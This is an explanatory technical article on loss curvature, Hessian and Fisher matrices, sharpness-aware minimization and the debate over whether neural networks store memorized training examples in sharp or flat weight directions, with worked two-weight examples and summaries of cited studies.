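# Aggregate and per-example loss curvature, and where neural networks store memorized examples

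## Loss, curvature and memorization

A neural network memorizes when its weights store information about particular training examples, beyond the patterns that many examples share. Some researchers hold that memorized examples sit where the network's loss is sharply curved. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) reported that the weight directions most involved in reciting memorized text are flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample of data. Both claims can be true, because the loss on one example can be sharply curved in a direction where the average loss is flat. Whether the claims conflict also depends on what each experiment counted as memorized.

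### Curvature in a model with two weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training data, usually averaged over examples. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Curvature is the rate at which those slopes change as the weights change. The entry in row i and column j of the Hessian matrix H is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes.

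Suppose a model has weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its two training examples have inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), both with a target of 4, and its loss is the average of half the squared errors. Weights of (1, 1) fit both examples and bring the loss to 0. At (2, 1), the errors are 3 and 1, and the gradient is (5, 3). The Hessian of the loss has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) for all values of the weights.

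A direction in weight space specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others, and is written as a vector u of length 1. The curvature along u is uᵀHu. For a change in w₁ alone, u is (1, 0) and the curvature is 5. The curvature is 8 when both weights increase equally, u = (1, 1)/√2, and 2 when one increases and the other decreases by the same amount, u = (1, −1)/√2. These last two directions are the eigenvectors of H, which means that multiplying them by H scales them without changing their direction. The scale factors, 8 and 2, are the eigenvalues of H, and they are also the largest and smallest curvatures in this model. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, here 10, which also equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

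From the minimum, a step of length 0.1 along u raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × uᵀHu, which is 0.04 along the steep eigenvector and 0.01 along the flat one. In a network with billions of weights, the difference between steep and flat directions is far larger, and the loss hardly changes along the flattest ones. For a general network, however, the formula holds only for small steps, and deleting a whole component of a weight matrix, as Merullo and colleagues do, may not be a small step.

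### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual term

Curvature gets into the loss by two routes. The loss can curve as a function of the network's outputs, as a squared error does, and the outputs can curve as functions of the weights. For n examples the Hessian splits accordingly:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖHᵢₖ

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the weights, and Cᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. rᵢₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and Hᵢₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. The first sum is the (generalized) Gauss-Newton matrix, and the second is the residual term.

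The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the usual classification loss are. Example i contributes (Jᵢu)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢu) to the curvature along u, and convexity makes this term nonnegative. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that positive curvature from one training example therefore cannot cancel against negative curvature from another. Averaging over many examples can still shrink a contribution that only one of them makes.

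The residual term vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights, as in the model above. It also vanishes if every rᵢₖ is zero, which for a squared error means that the network fits every example exactly. Otherwise, the Gauss-Newton matrix can differ greatly from the true Hessian, even in a tiny two-layer network. Suppose the output is w₁w₂, with both weights at 1 and a target of 4, so that the error is −3. The Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The residual term has rows (0, −3) and (−3, 0). Their sum, the true Hessian, has eigenvalue −1 along (1, 1) and 3 along (1, −1), so the Gauss-Newton matrix gives the wrong sign for the curvature in the first direction and misses the curvature in the second. If the target is 1, which the network already produces, the two matrices agree.

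A ReLU unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU network with a single active hidden unit computes the same product w₁w₂. Its Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrix can therefore differ in the entries that pair weights from different layers. Martens's remark that the two matrices coincide for ReLU networks is true only for weights within one layer.

Most of the networks in this literature train on softmax cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so a network can approach a perfect fit but never reach it. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove that the difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix goes to zero as the slopes rᵢₖ do, provided the outputs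 are smooth enough in the weights. The residual term is therefore small for well-fitted examples, but not necessarily small relative to the Gauss-Newton matrix. With two classes and probability p on the correct one, the residual term carries a factor of 1 − p and the Gauss-Newton matrix a factor of p(1 − p), so the two shrink together as p approaches 1.

### The Fisher matrix and its misnamed relative

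The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics. To construct it, we draw a label for each input from the model's own predicted probabilities and compute the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix of all the pairwise products of its entries. The Fisher matrix F is the average of these matrices over the drawn labels and the inputs. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. For a small weight change d, ½dᵀFd approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

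For softmax cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix if we treat the softmax as part of the loss, not as the last step of the network. The matrix Cᵢ is then diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Cᵢ doesn't depend on the label, so averaging over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged. Martens shows that the equality holds for all losses that are negative log-likelihoods of an exponential family in its natural parameters, including squared error.

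For given weights, the Fisher matrix therefore does not depend on the training labels. A wrong training label can affect it only by changing the weights during training. Merullo and colleagues draw their labels from the model, as the definition requires, so they can run their analysis on unlabelled data. They approximate the Fisher matrix with K-FAC, which builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

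Many machine learning papers compute the Fisher matrix with the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model, and call the result the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues argue that the name is a historical misnomer, because the quantity is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix. (Statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning calls the Fisher.) The empirical Fisher can differ completely from the Fisher. In the two-weight model at its minimum, both errors are 0, so both gradients are 0 and the empirical Fisher is a matrix of zeros, while the Fisher and the Hessian still have eigenvalues 8 and 2. For a two-class classifier that puts 99% on the correct label, the factor in front is 0.0099 in the Fisher and 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher. Because the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes on examples the network has fitted, it is awkward for studying memorization,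 where those are the examples of interest.

### What counts as memorized

Randomly labeled examples offer the cleanest test of memorization, because nothing connects the images to their labels, so a network that gets them right has stored them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image classifiers with unchanged settings. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on test images, which is no better than chance. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels still reached 95.20%. Networks also fitted images of Gaussian noise.

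When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Later experiments build on this mix of clean and corrupted data. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, and its accuracy on held-out images was 68.7%, against 77.2% for the same model trained on clean labels. The 2026 paper *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* mixes images of Gaussian noise into CIFAR-10. With these mixtures, the experimenter knows which examples the network can only have memorized, but not whether naturally memorized content behaves like planted noise.

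Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorization in ordinary data, by asking what would have happened without the example. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and the example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the label memorization score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without i]

where h is the trained model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If models trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 15% of the time, its score is 0.80. A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the other cats suffice.

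Retraining without each example would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of ImageNet examples had a memorization score of 0.3 or more, and these were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled images. They also tried retraining only the last layer, using fixed features from a network trained on all the data, but this failed completely to detect the memorized examples. They take this as evidence that most memorization happens in the deeper representation, though the result doesn't show which layers are involved.

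The usual test of memorization in language models is verbatim continuation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) counts a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage, produces the string by picking the likeliest token at every step. For example, a phone number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with the number from its training data. Merullo and colleagues apply this test to OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Their paper gives the prompt as 64 tokens and the continuation as 48 in one place, and the reverse in another. For a separate set of historical quotations, they require a continuation of only 8 tokens.

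An eight-token match may not show memorization, because a capable model can guess some text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on matched passages from outside it. The model reproduced 10-token continuations of the outside passages about 24% as often as those of the training passages, and its successes on the outside passages cannot be memory. This makes a match on the quotation set weaker evidence of memorization than a match on 48 tokens. It does not discredit the quotation set, because the result concerns a larger model and a different kind of text, and famous quotations probably occur many times in any web corpus. Cooper and colleagues also stress that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out, so an edit that stops a recitation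 may leave some of the information in place.

These criteria can disagree about the same item. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost verbatim, but a reference model that had not been trained on the target data completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions had a close match from OLMo-3-32B and none from the reference model. Repetition can also make the measures disagree. If a passage occurs a thousand times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the passage's leave-one-out score is near zero even if the model reproduces it perfectly.

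### Memorization is not overfitting

Overfitting is the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Some earlier work defined memorization as this gap. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject that definition in *SoK*, a survey of the definitions in use, partly because the gap is an average and cannot identify a single memorized example. The distinction between overfitting and memorization matters in practice for natural data, but not for fully random labels, where the network memorizes every example and does no better than guessing on test data.

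Feldman and Zhang found that removing the highly memorized 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, against 2.6% for a random set of the same size. They explain that natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes, and a model may classify a rare test image correctly only if it has memorized the one training image that resembles it. They identified 1,462 ImageNet test images whose accuracy depended strongly on particular memorized training images, and 1,298 of these depended on a single training image. So memorization can improve performance on new data, which distinguishes it from overfitting, by definition a shortfall on new data. A correlation between curvature and the generalization gap therefore does not by itself show where in the weights a memorized example is stored.

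## What a claim about sharpness can measure

Researchers use the word "sharp" for several measurements. They may differentiate the loss with respect to the inputs or the weights, for one example or averaged over many. They may compare two networks or two directions inside one network, at the end of training or averaged over the whole run. They also have to reduce a matrix of curvatures to a single number, which they can do in several ways.

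### Inputs, weights and the moment of measurement

Input curvature and weight curvature differ even in the two-weight model of the previous section, where the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the loss is half the squared error. For one example, the weight Hessian is xxᵀ, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of the input. The input Hessian is wwᵀ, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of the weight vector. With weights of (1, 1), the input curvature is 2 for any example. The weight curvature is 10 for both training examples and would be 1,000 for an input ten times as long.

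Input curvature describes how the loss responds to small changes in the example, so it doesn't show which weights store the example. It also depends on how the input is encoded. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) points out that reversible preprocessing, such as standardizing the pixels, changes the slopes of the network's output with respect to its input.

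Curvature changes during training, so the result depends on when it is measured. In a two-class classifier, for instance, the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature falls from 0.25 when the two classes are predicted to be equally likely towards zero as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1. An example that took a long time to fit may therefore show little curvature at the end of training, while an average over training still includes the earlier values.

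The top eigenvalue of the averaged loss usually falls early in training, then climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and oscillates around that value (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*). If the learning rate changes on a schedule, 2/η changes too, and the top eigenvalue follows it. Two networks that finish training at different learning rates can therefore differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to memorization.

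That threshold applies to training on the full dataset at every step. With small random batches, the top Hessian eigenvalue of the full loss settles below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Batch Sharpness, a measure of curvature on the batches themselves, settles at 2/η instead. So a network's loss curvature on a few examples can differ from its curvature on the whole dataset at the same point in training.

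The claim that memorizing networks end in sharp minima compares whole networks. Merullo and colleagues instead rank the directions within one network by curvature. Neither comparison determines the result of the other. For example, doubling every curvature in a network makes it sharper but doesn't change the ranking of its directions.

### From a matrix to a number

The top eigenvalue and the trace can rank two networks differently. A network with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100 has a larger top eigenvalue than one with a thousand eigenvalues of 1, but its trace is a tenth as large.

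Sharpness can also be measured as the largest rise in the loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) shows that, at a minimum, this worst-case rise is about ρ²λ₁/2 for small ρ, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a step of length ρ in a random direction, the average rise is ρ²/(2D) times the trace, where D is the number of weights. Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise is mostly ρ times the length of the gradient, so it measures the slope more than the curvature.

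We can also choose a direction u and compute the curvature along it, uᵀHu. A claim about where a network stores something requires this kind of measurement, because neither the top eigenvalue nor the trace measures curvature along a direction chosen in advance. Kalra and colleagues use the direction of the next training step. For plain gradient descent, the curvature along this direction is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted toward the directions in which the gradient is large, so it can't exceed the top eigenvalue. They estimate it by finding the smallest step that increases the loss. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss, few enough to be practical for OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also measure the curvature of the loss on the original training data along the steps of later fine-tuning, so the loss and the direction can come from different data.

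### Averaging over examples

Let Hᵢ be the Hessian of the loss on example i, and H the average of these matrices over n examples. The trace of H is the average of the traces. This follows because the trace is a sum of diagonal entries, and averaging matrices averages each entry separately:

tr(H) = (1/n) Σᵢ tr(Hᵢ)

The top eigenvalue behaves differently. For any direction u of length 1,

uᵀHu = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵀHᵢu ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ λ₁(Hᵢ)

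because the curvature of Hᵢ along u can't exceed its top eigenvalue. This is true for every u, including the steepest direction of H, so the top eigenvalue of the average is at most the average of the top eigenvalues. The two are equal only if some direction is the steepest one for every example. Neither proof assumes that curvature is positive, so both results hold for the full Hessian as well as for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

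In the two-weight model, the examples have inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each example's Hessian has a top eigenvalue of 10. The averaged Hessian has a top eigenvalue of 8, because the inputs' directions only partly overlap. If both inputs were (3, 1), it would be 10. If the second input were (1, −3), which is at right angles to the first, the averaged Hessian would have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the curvature would be 5 in every direction. The trace is 10 in all three cases.

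The gap between the average of the per-example top eigenvalues and the top eigenvalue of the average Hessian can grow with the number of examples. Suppose the loss Hessians of n examples each have one nonzero eigenvalue, c, and their corresponding eigenvectors are all at right angles to each other. The average of the top eigenvalues is c, but the top eigenvalue of the average Hessian is c/n. With a million such examples, the averaged loss is a million times less curved in its most curved direction than each example's loss is in its own. The trace of the average Hessian is still c, divided equally among a million directions.

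### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that tries to lower the worst loss within distance ρ of the weights, not just the loss at the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Finding the worst point exactly would take far too much computation, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step. At each training step, it computes the gradient g on a batch, moves the weights w to w + ρg/‖g‖, and computes a second gradient there. It then goes back to w and takes an ordinary step with the second gradient.

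Foret and colleagues found that a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 ended with a top eigenvalue of about 24 without SAM and about 1.0 with it. In a related network, test error fell from 2.2% to 1.6% with SAM.

In practice, Foret and colleagues split each batch across several processors, and each processor made its own uphill move using its own m examples. The method therefore penalizes the average of the worst-case rises in many small groups, which they call m-sharpness, rather than the worst-case rise in the average loss. If m is the size of the dataset, all examples share one uphill move, and if m is 1, each example gets its own. As with top eigenvalues, the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so for given weights, splitting the groups further cannot lower m-sharpness.

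In a small network on CIFAR-10, smaller values of m tended to give lower test error, and m-sharpness predicted the generalization gap better as m fell. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) attributes the benefit of small m to the noise in gradients from small groups. But *VASSO* (2025) reports experiments in which gradient variance doesn't explain the benefit, and warns that the pattern may not hold for every network.

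### Which sharpness SAM reduces

Wen and colleagues study what SAM does after it brings the loss close to a minimum. A network with more weights than it needs has many minima, which can form a continuous surface in weight space, and SAM drifts slowly along this surface. They prove that the drift lowers the top eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian if every step uses the full dataset, and lowers its trace if every step uses a single example.

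With the full dataset, the uphill move exaggerates the steep directions until the weights bounce back and forth along the top eigenvector. The second gradient then reflects how the curvature in that direction varies along the surface, which pushes the weights slightly towards lower λ₁. With single examples, each step pushes down λ₁(Hᵢ) for one example, and over many steps the average falls. In the setting studied, each Hᵢ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so λ₁(Hᵢ) equals tr(Hᵢ), and the average is the trace of H.

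One of their illustrations has four weights and two examples, whose losses are F₁(w₁, w₂)w₃² and F₂(w₁, w₂)w₄², with F₁ always larger than F₂. At any minimum, w₃ and w₄ are zero, and each example's loss has curvature only along its own weight. Full-dataset SAM finds the minimum with the smallest F₁, regardless of F₂, while single-example SAM finds the one with the smallest F₁ + F₂. So a method that lowers the top eigenvalue of the average loss's Hessian can leave the curvature unchanged in a direction that affects only one example.

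The theorems need conditions that ordinary training mostly doesn't meet:

- The full-dataset theorem assumes a smooth loss whose minima form a smooth surface, and a top eigenvalue strictly above the second. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and softmax cross-entropy on perfectly fitted data only approaches its minimum.
- It also needs ρ to be small compared with the learning rate. In their ImageNet runs, Foret and colleagues kept ρ at 0.05 while the learning rate decayed from 1.0, so the ratio grew as training went on.
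- The single-example theorem assumes one output per example, an exact fit, and output gradients that are linearly independent across examples. A ten-class classifier can have up to nine nonzero eigenvalues in each example's Gauss-Newton matrix, and then the average of the λ₁(Hᵢ) can be smaller than the trace.

Neither theorem covers batches of intermediate size, which nearly everyone uses. Wen and colleagues show that the proof doesn't extend to them because, when two batches have different top eigenvectors, there may be no point at which each batch's gradient aligns with its own top eigenvector.

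Still, SAM with ordinary batches seems to lower the top eigenvalue. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) tests two architectures on CIFAR-100, with 18 values of ρ and batches of 32 to 512 images. In nearly all settings, the top eigenvalue was smaller at larger ρ, until ρ was large enough to make training unstable. The eigenvalue was measured at each run's point of best test accuracy, which may not be the end of training. A theoretical analysis in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) finds that SAM reduces the top eigenvalue effectively when its uphill move is closely aligned with the top eigenvector. The paper proposes a variant of SAM that occasionally estimates this eigenvector.

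### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues object that most measures of sharpness depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive number α and divide the second layer by α, the network computes the same function. But the curvatures within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second layer grow by the same factor.

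The ReLU network with one hidden unit from the previous section outputs w₁w₂ for an input of 1. If the target is 1, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian at weights (1, 1) is 2. At (10, 0.1) the network gives the same output as before for every input, but the Hessian has rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100), and its top eigenvalue is 100.01. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The same is true of the trace, and they find a similar problem with the worst loss in a small ball. Rescaling can't make this example arbitrarily flat, however, because the top eigenvalue at weights (α, 1/α) is α² + 1/α², which is never below 2.

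Because rescaling can change the curvature, a difference in top eigenvalue between two networks may reflect scale alone, though two networks trained in the same way won't necessarily differ by a large rescaling. One response is to use a measure that rescaling can't change, such as the Fisher-Rao norm. It is based on θᵀFθ, where θ is the vector of all weights and F is the Fisher matrix. Rescaling changes the curvature and the squared weights by inverse factors, so their product stays the same.

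In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured sharpness with the Fisher-Rao norm and a second invariant measure that covers only the final classifier layer. By these measures, networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation were often sharper than networks trained without them, and they generalized better. Whether SAM makes a network flatter can therefore depend on the measure.

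Rescaling can also change the ranking of directions within one network, so a ranking that mixes layers is unreliable. In the example above, the curvature along w₂ is 10,000 times that along w₁ when α is 10, and the order reverses when α is 0.1. Merullo and colleagues rank directions within each weight matrix separately. This helps because scaling a whole layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor.

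It doesn't remove the problem completely, because we can rescale a single hidden unit in the same way. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 reduces the curvature along those incoming weights a hundredfold, but leaves the curvature along other units' weights in the same matrix unchanged. Training probably limits this rescaling, because weight decay penalizes squared weights, and for a given function the penalty is lowest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length.

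Measuring how much the loss rises when a weight is deleted avoids the ambiguity. At a minimum of the loss, deleting a weight w raises the loss, to second order, by half its curvature times w², and rescaling leaves this product unchanged. Rescaling a network into an equivalent one can therefore change which weight is flatter, but not how much deleting each weight raises the loss.

### Where "flat" begins

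Calling a direction flat also requires a cutoff. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) computed all 4,611 eigenvalues for small recurrent networks that had learned to remember three binary signals. A few directions accounted for almost all the curvature, and the effective number of curved directions was about 23. The remaining eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between sharp and flat.

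| Cutoff, as a fraction of the top eigenvalue | Directions below it (median of five networks) | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 0.000001 | 2,896 | 62.8% |
| 0.00001 | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 0.0001 | 4,145 | 89.9% |
| 0.001 | 4,418 | 95.8% |
| 0.01 | 4,565 | 99.0% |

So anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the network counts as flat, depending on the cutoff. A step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0000005 in a direction just below the strictest cutoff, and by about 0.05 in a direction just below the loosest. These are tiny networks, and a language model's spectrum may look different. But without a gap in the spectrum, it is easier to defend the claim that memorized content sits in flatter directions than other content does than the claim that it sits in "the flat directions". An experiment that removes flat directions has to choose a cutoff,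 and its result may depend on that choice.

The loss in these measurements is the squared difference between a network's outputs and its starting outputs, not the loss on the memory task. The starting network is an exact minimum of this loss, so the slope there is zero and no curvature is negative. For the task loss, the same networks had a small remaining slope and several hundred negative eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues moved four networks 300 steps along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest. That loss grew roughly tenfold, and the slope contributed at least a hundred times as much per step as the curvature did.

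## The claim that memorizing networks end in sharp minima

The claim combines a 1990s argument that flat minima generalize well with experiments on small image classifiers from about 2016 to 2020. Some of those experiments varied the training settings but not the labels, so they did not measure memorization. A 2025 study repeated the comparison between true and random labels, and also produced sharper minima without any memorization.

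### Flat minima and description length

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) presented a training algorithm that searches for flat regions of the loss. Their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued for flat minima using the principle of minimum description length, which favors the model that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the error, so a description of the network can round off the weights and use fewer bits.

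Curvature determines how much the weights can be rounded for a given increase in loss. In the two-weight model, whose curvatures are 8 and 2, the loss rises by 0.01 from its minimum after a change of 0.05 along the steep eigenvector or 0.1 along the flat one. The flat coordinate therefore needs half the precision, which saves one bit. In general, dividing a direction's curvature by four saves one bit.

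A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 carry about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all has to store that much. True labels follow patterns, so a network may fit them with fewer bits. By this argument, a memorizing network needs more precise weights, and its loss therefore has more curvature.

However, the increase could be tiny. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights. It could hold 166,000 bits by storing 0.015 more bits in each weight, which corresponds to about 2% more curvature in every direction. The argument is also compatible with the network holding those bits in a few directions where curvature increases much more.

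Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied their algorithm to stock-market prediction, where it beat ordinary training, weight decay and the weight-pruning method optimal brain surgeon. These results are evidence about generalization rather than memorization.

### Batch size and learning rate

Keskar and colleagues applied the idea to modern networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They found that networks trained with large batches ended in sharper minima and generalized worse than those trained with small batches. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss when each weight w can move by up to α(|w| + 1), where α is a small constant. The experiment compared batch sizes rather than true and random labels, so the sharper minima don't necessarily reflect more memorization.

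Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, argue that what matters is the learning rate η divided by the batch size S. Each training step follows the gradient of a random batch, and this ratio sets how strongly the randomness shakes the weights. Near a minimum with zero loss, if the covariance of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian H, the average loss while training jitters around the minimum is

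E(L) = (η/4S) tr(H)

If two networks have the same average loss, the one with five times the ratio therefore has a fifth of the trace.

They tested the prediction on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), using four-layer networks that had reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks trained with higher ratios had smaller top eigenvalues and were more accurate on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a training schedule that alternated between batch sizes gave a top eigenvalue of 9.04, compared with 19.46 for constant settings. The training losses were almost equal (0.057 and 0.056), and test accuracy was 90.2% with the alternating schedule and 88.2% with constant settings. Changing only the schedule can therefore halve a network's sharpness, even with the same labels.

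Jastrzębski and colleagues also trained networks with 256 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing 25% or 50% of the labels with random ones. They varied the batch size from 25 to 1,000 and the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1, trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and examined networks that fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels. The size of the Hessian had a correlation of −0.58 with the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S), and networks trained at higher ratios generalized better. So these networks differed in sharpness even though all had memorized their random labels. The experiment doesn't measure whether memorization made them sharper than networks trained on clean labels.

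### True labels against random labels

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, made the direct comparison. They trained VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels until the networks made no training errors. They then applied Keskar's measure, with α set to 0.0005. In the larger cases, the networks with random labels were sharper, as expected. In the smaller cases, they were less sharp than the networks with true labels. (The text describes these as bigger and smaller networks, while the figure's caption refers to subsets of the training data.)

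Sharpness also did poorly in a second experiment, in which Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labeled images and a varying number of randomly labeled ones. Every network fitted the correct labels perfectly, and test error rose with the number of random labels. The size of the weights tracked this rise, but sharpness did not track it well.

They concluded that sharpness has to be considered together with the size of the weights, and justified this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test error of a network whose weights have random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

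expected test loss ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m]

Here m is the number of training examples, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the expected sharpness is the average rise in the training loss due to the noise. At a minimum, for small σ, the expected sharpness is about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. Less noise lowers the expected sharpness but raises the term with ‖w‖²/2σ². That ratio acts as a description length and quadruples when σ is halved.

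Neyshabur and colleagues plotted expected sharpness against the size of the weights relative to the noise. At the same expected sharpness, such as 0.05, networks trained on random labels had larger weights relative to the noise. This difference holds even where sharpness alone ranks the networks in the wrong order. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes the study as primarily qualitative. It also cites a later comparison of more than 10,000 models trained on ordinary data, in which two measures combining sharpness and weight size had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398 with generalization.

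Other early results mostly agree that random labels give sharper minima. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) plots the loss along lines between minima for CIFAR-10, and the flat region around each minimum is wider with natural labels. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses a measure designed to withstand the rescaling objection. It tests networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the share of random labels drawn from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Networks fitting random labels tended to have sharper minima by this measure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) lists the sharpness of minima among the reported differences between real and random labels.

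*Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations* (2020), by W. Ronny Huang and colleagues, connected sharp minima with tight decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a classifier switches from one class to another. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the paper found sharper-looking loss landscapes in networks that had memorized their data or had otherwise reached minima that generalize badly. Pictures of loss landscapes usually show the loss on a plane through the trained weights, spanned by two random directions. The average curvature along a random direction is the trace divided by the number of weights, so the pictures reveal little about the curvature along any particular direction. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' own networks, regularization often made the pictures look broader while measures of sharpness that are unaffected by rescaling increased.

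### Sharper minima with and without memorization

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, whether or not the network memorized anything. They first fitted small networks to mathematical functions of two variables, using 10,000 input-output pairs per function, and stopped training each network at a loss of 300. The networks fitting the complex Rosenbrock and Beale functions had sharpness between 20 and 50. Three other functions gave values between 5 and 10, and the two simplest functions gave the lowest values. Several functions had similar generalization gaps but different sharpness. However, the networks were still far from a minimum when training stopped, so the slope of the loss probably contributed to these values.

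The next experiment reproduces Huang's result using three-layer networks trained to separate two concentric circles of points, 100 in all. Mason-Williams and colleagues raised the probability of a random label from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and trained 100 networks at each level. They measured sharpness with the Fisher-Rao norm and with relative flatness, the invariant measure of the final layer mentioned earlier. Despite its name, relative flatness is larger for sharper minima.

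By both measures, the networks trained on randomized labels were substantially sharper than those trained on clean labels. Their decision boundaries were tight and irregular, and their test accuracy was generally lower. But the two groups differed in length of training as well as in labels. The networks with clean labels trained for 300 passes through the data and those with randomized labels for 20,000, because random labels take longer to fit.

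They then kept the labels correct and moved the circles closer together by raising the ratio of the inner radius to the outer one from 0 to 0.9. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, yet both measures of sharpness increased as the gap narrowed. A minimum can therefore become sharper without memorization. The increase was much smaller than with random labels, by orders of magnitude for relative flatness. Some of it may come from the fixed training time of 300 passes, because a network with a narrow gap to fit may end up less certain of its predictions, which raises its curvature through the factor p(1 − p).

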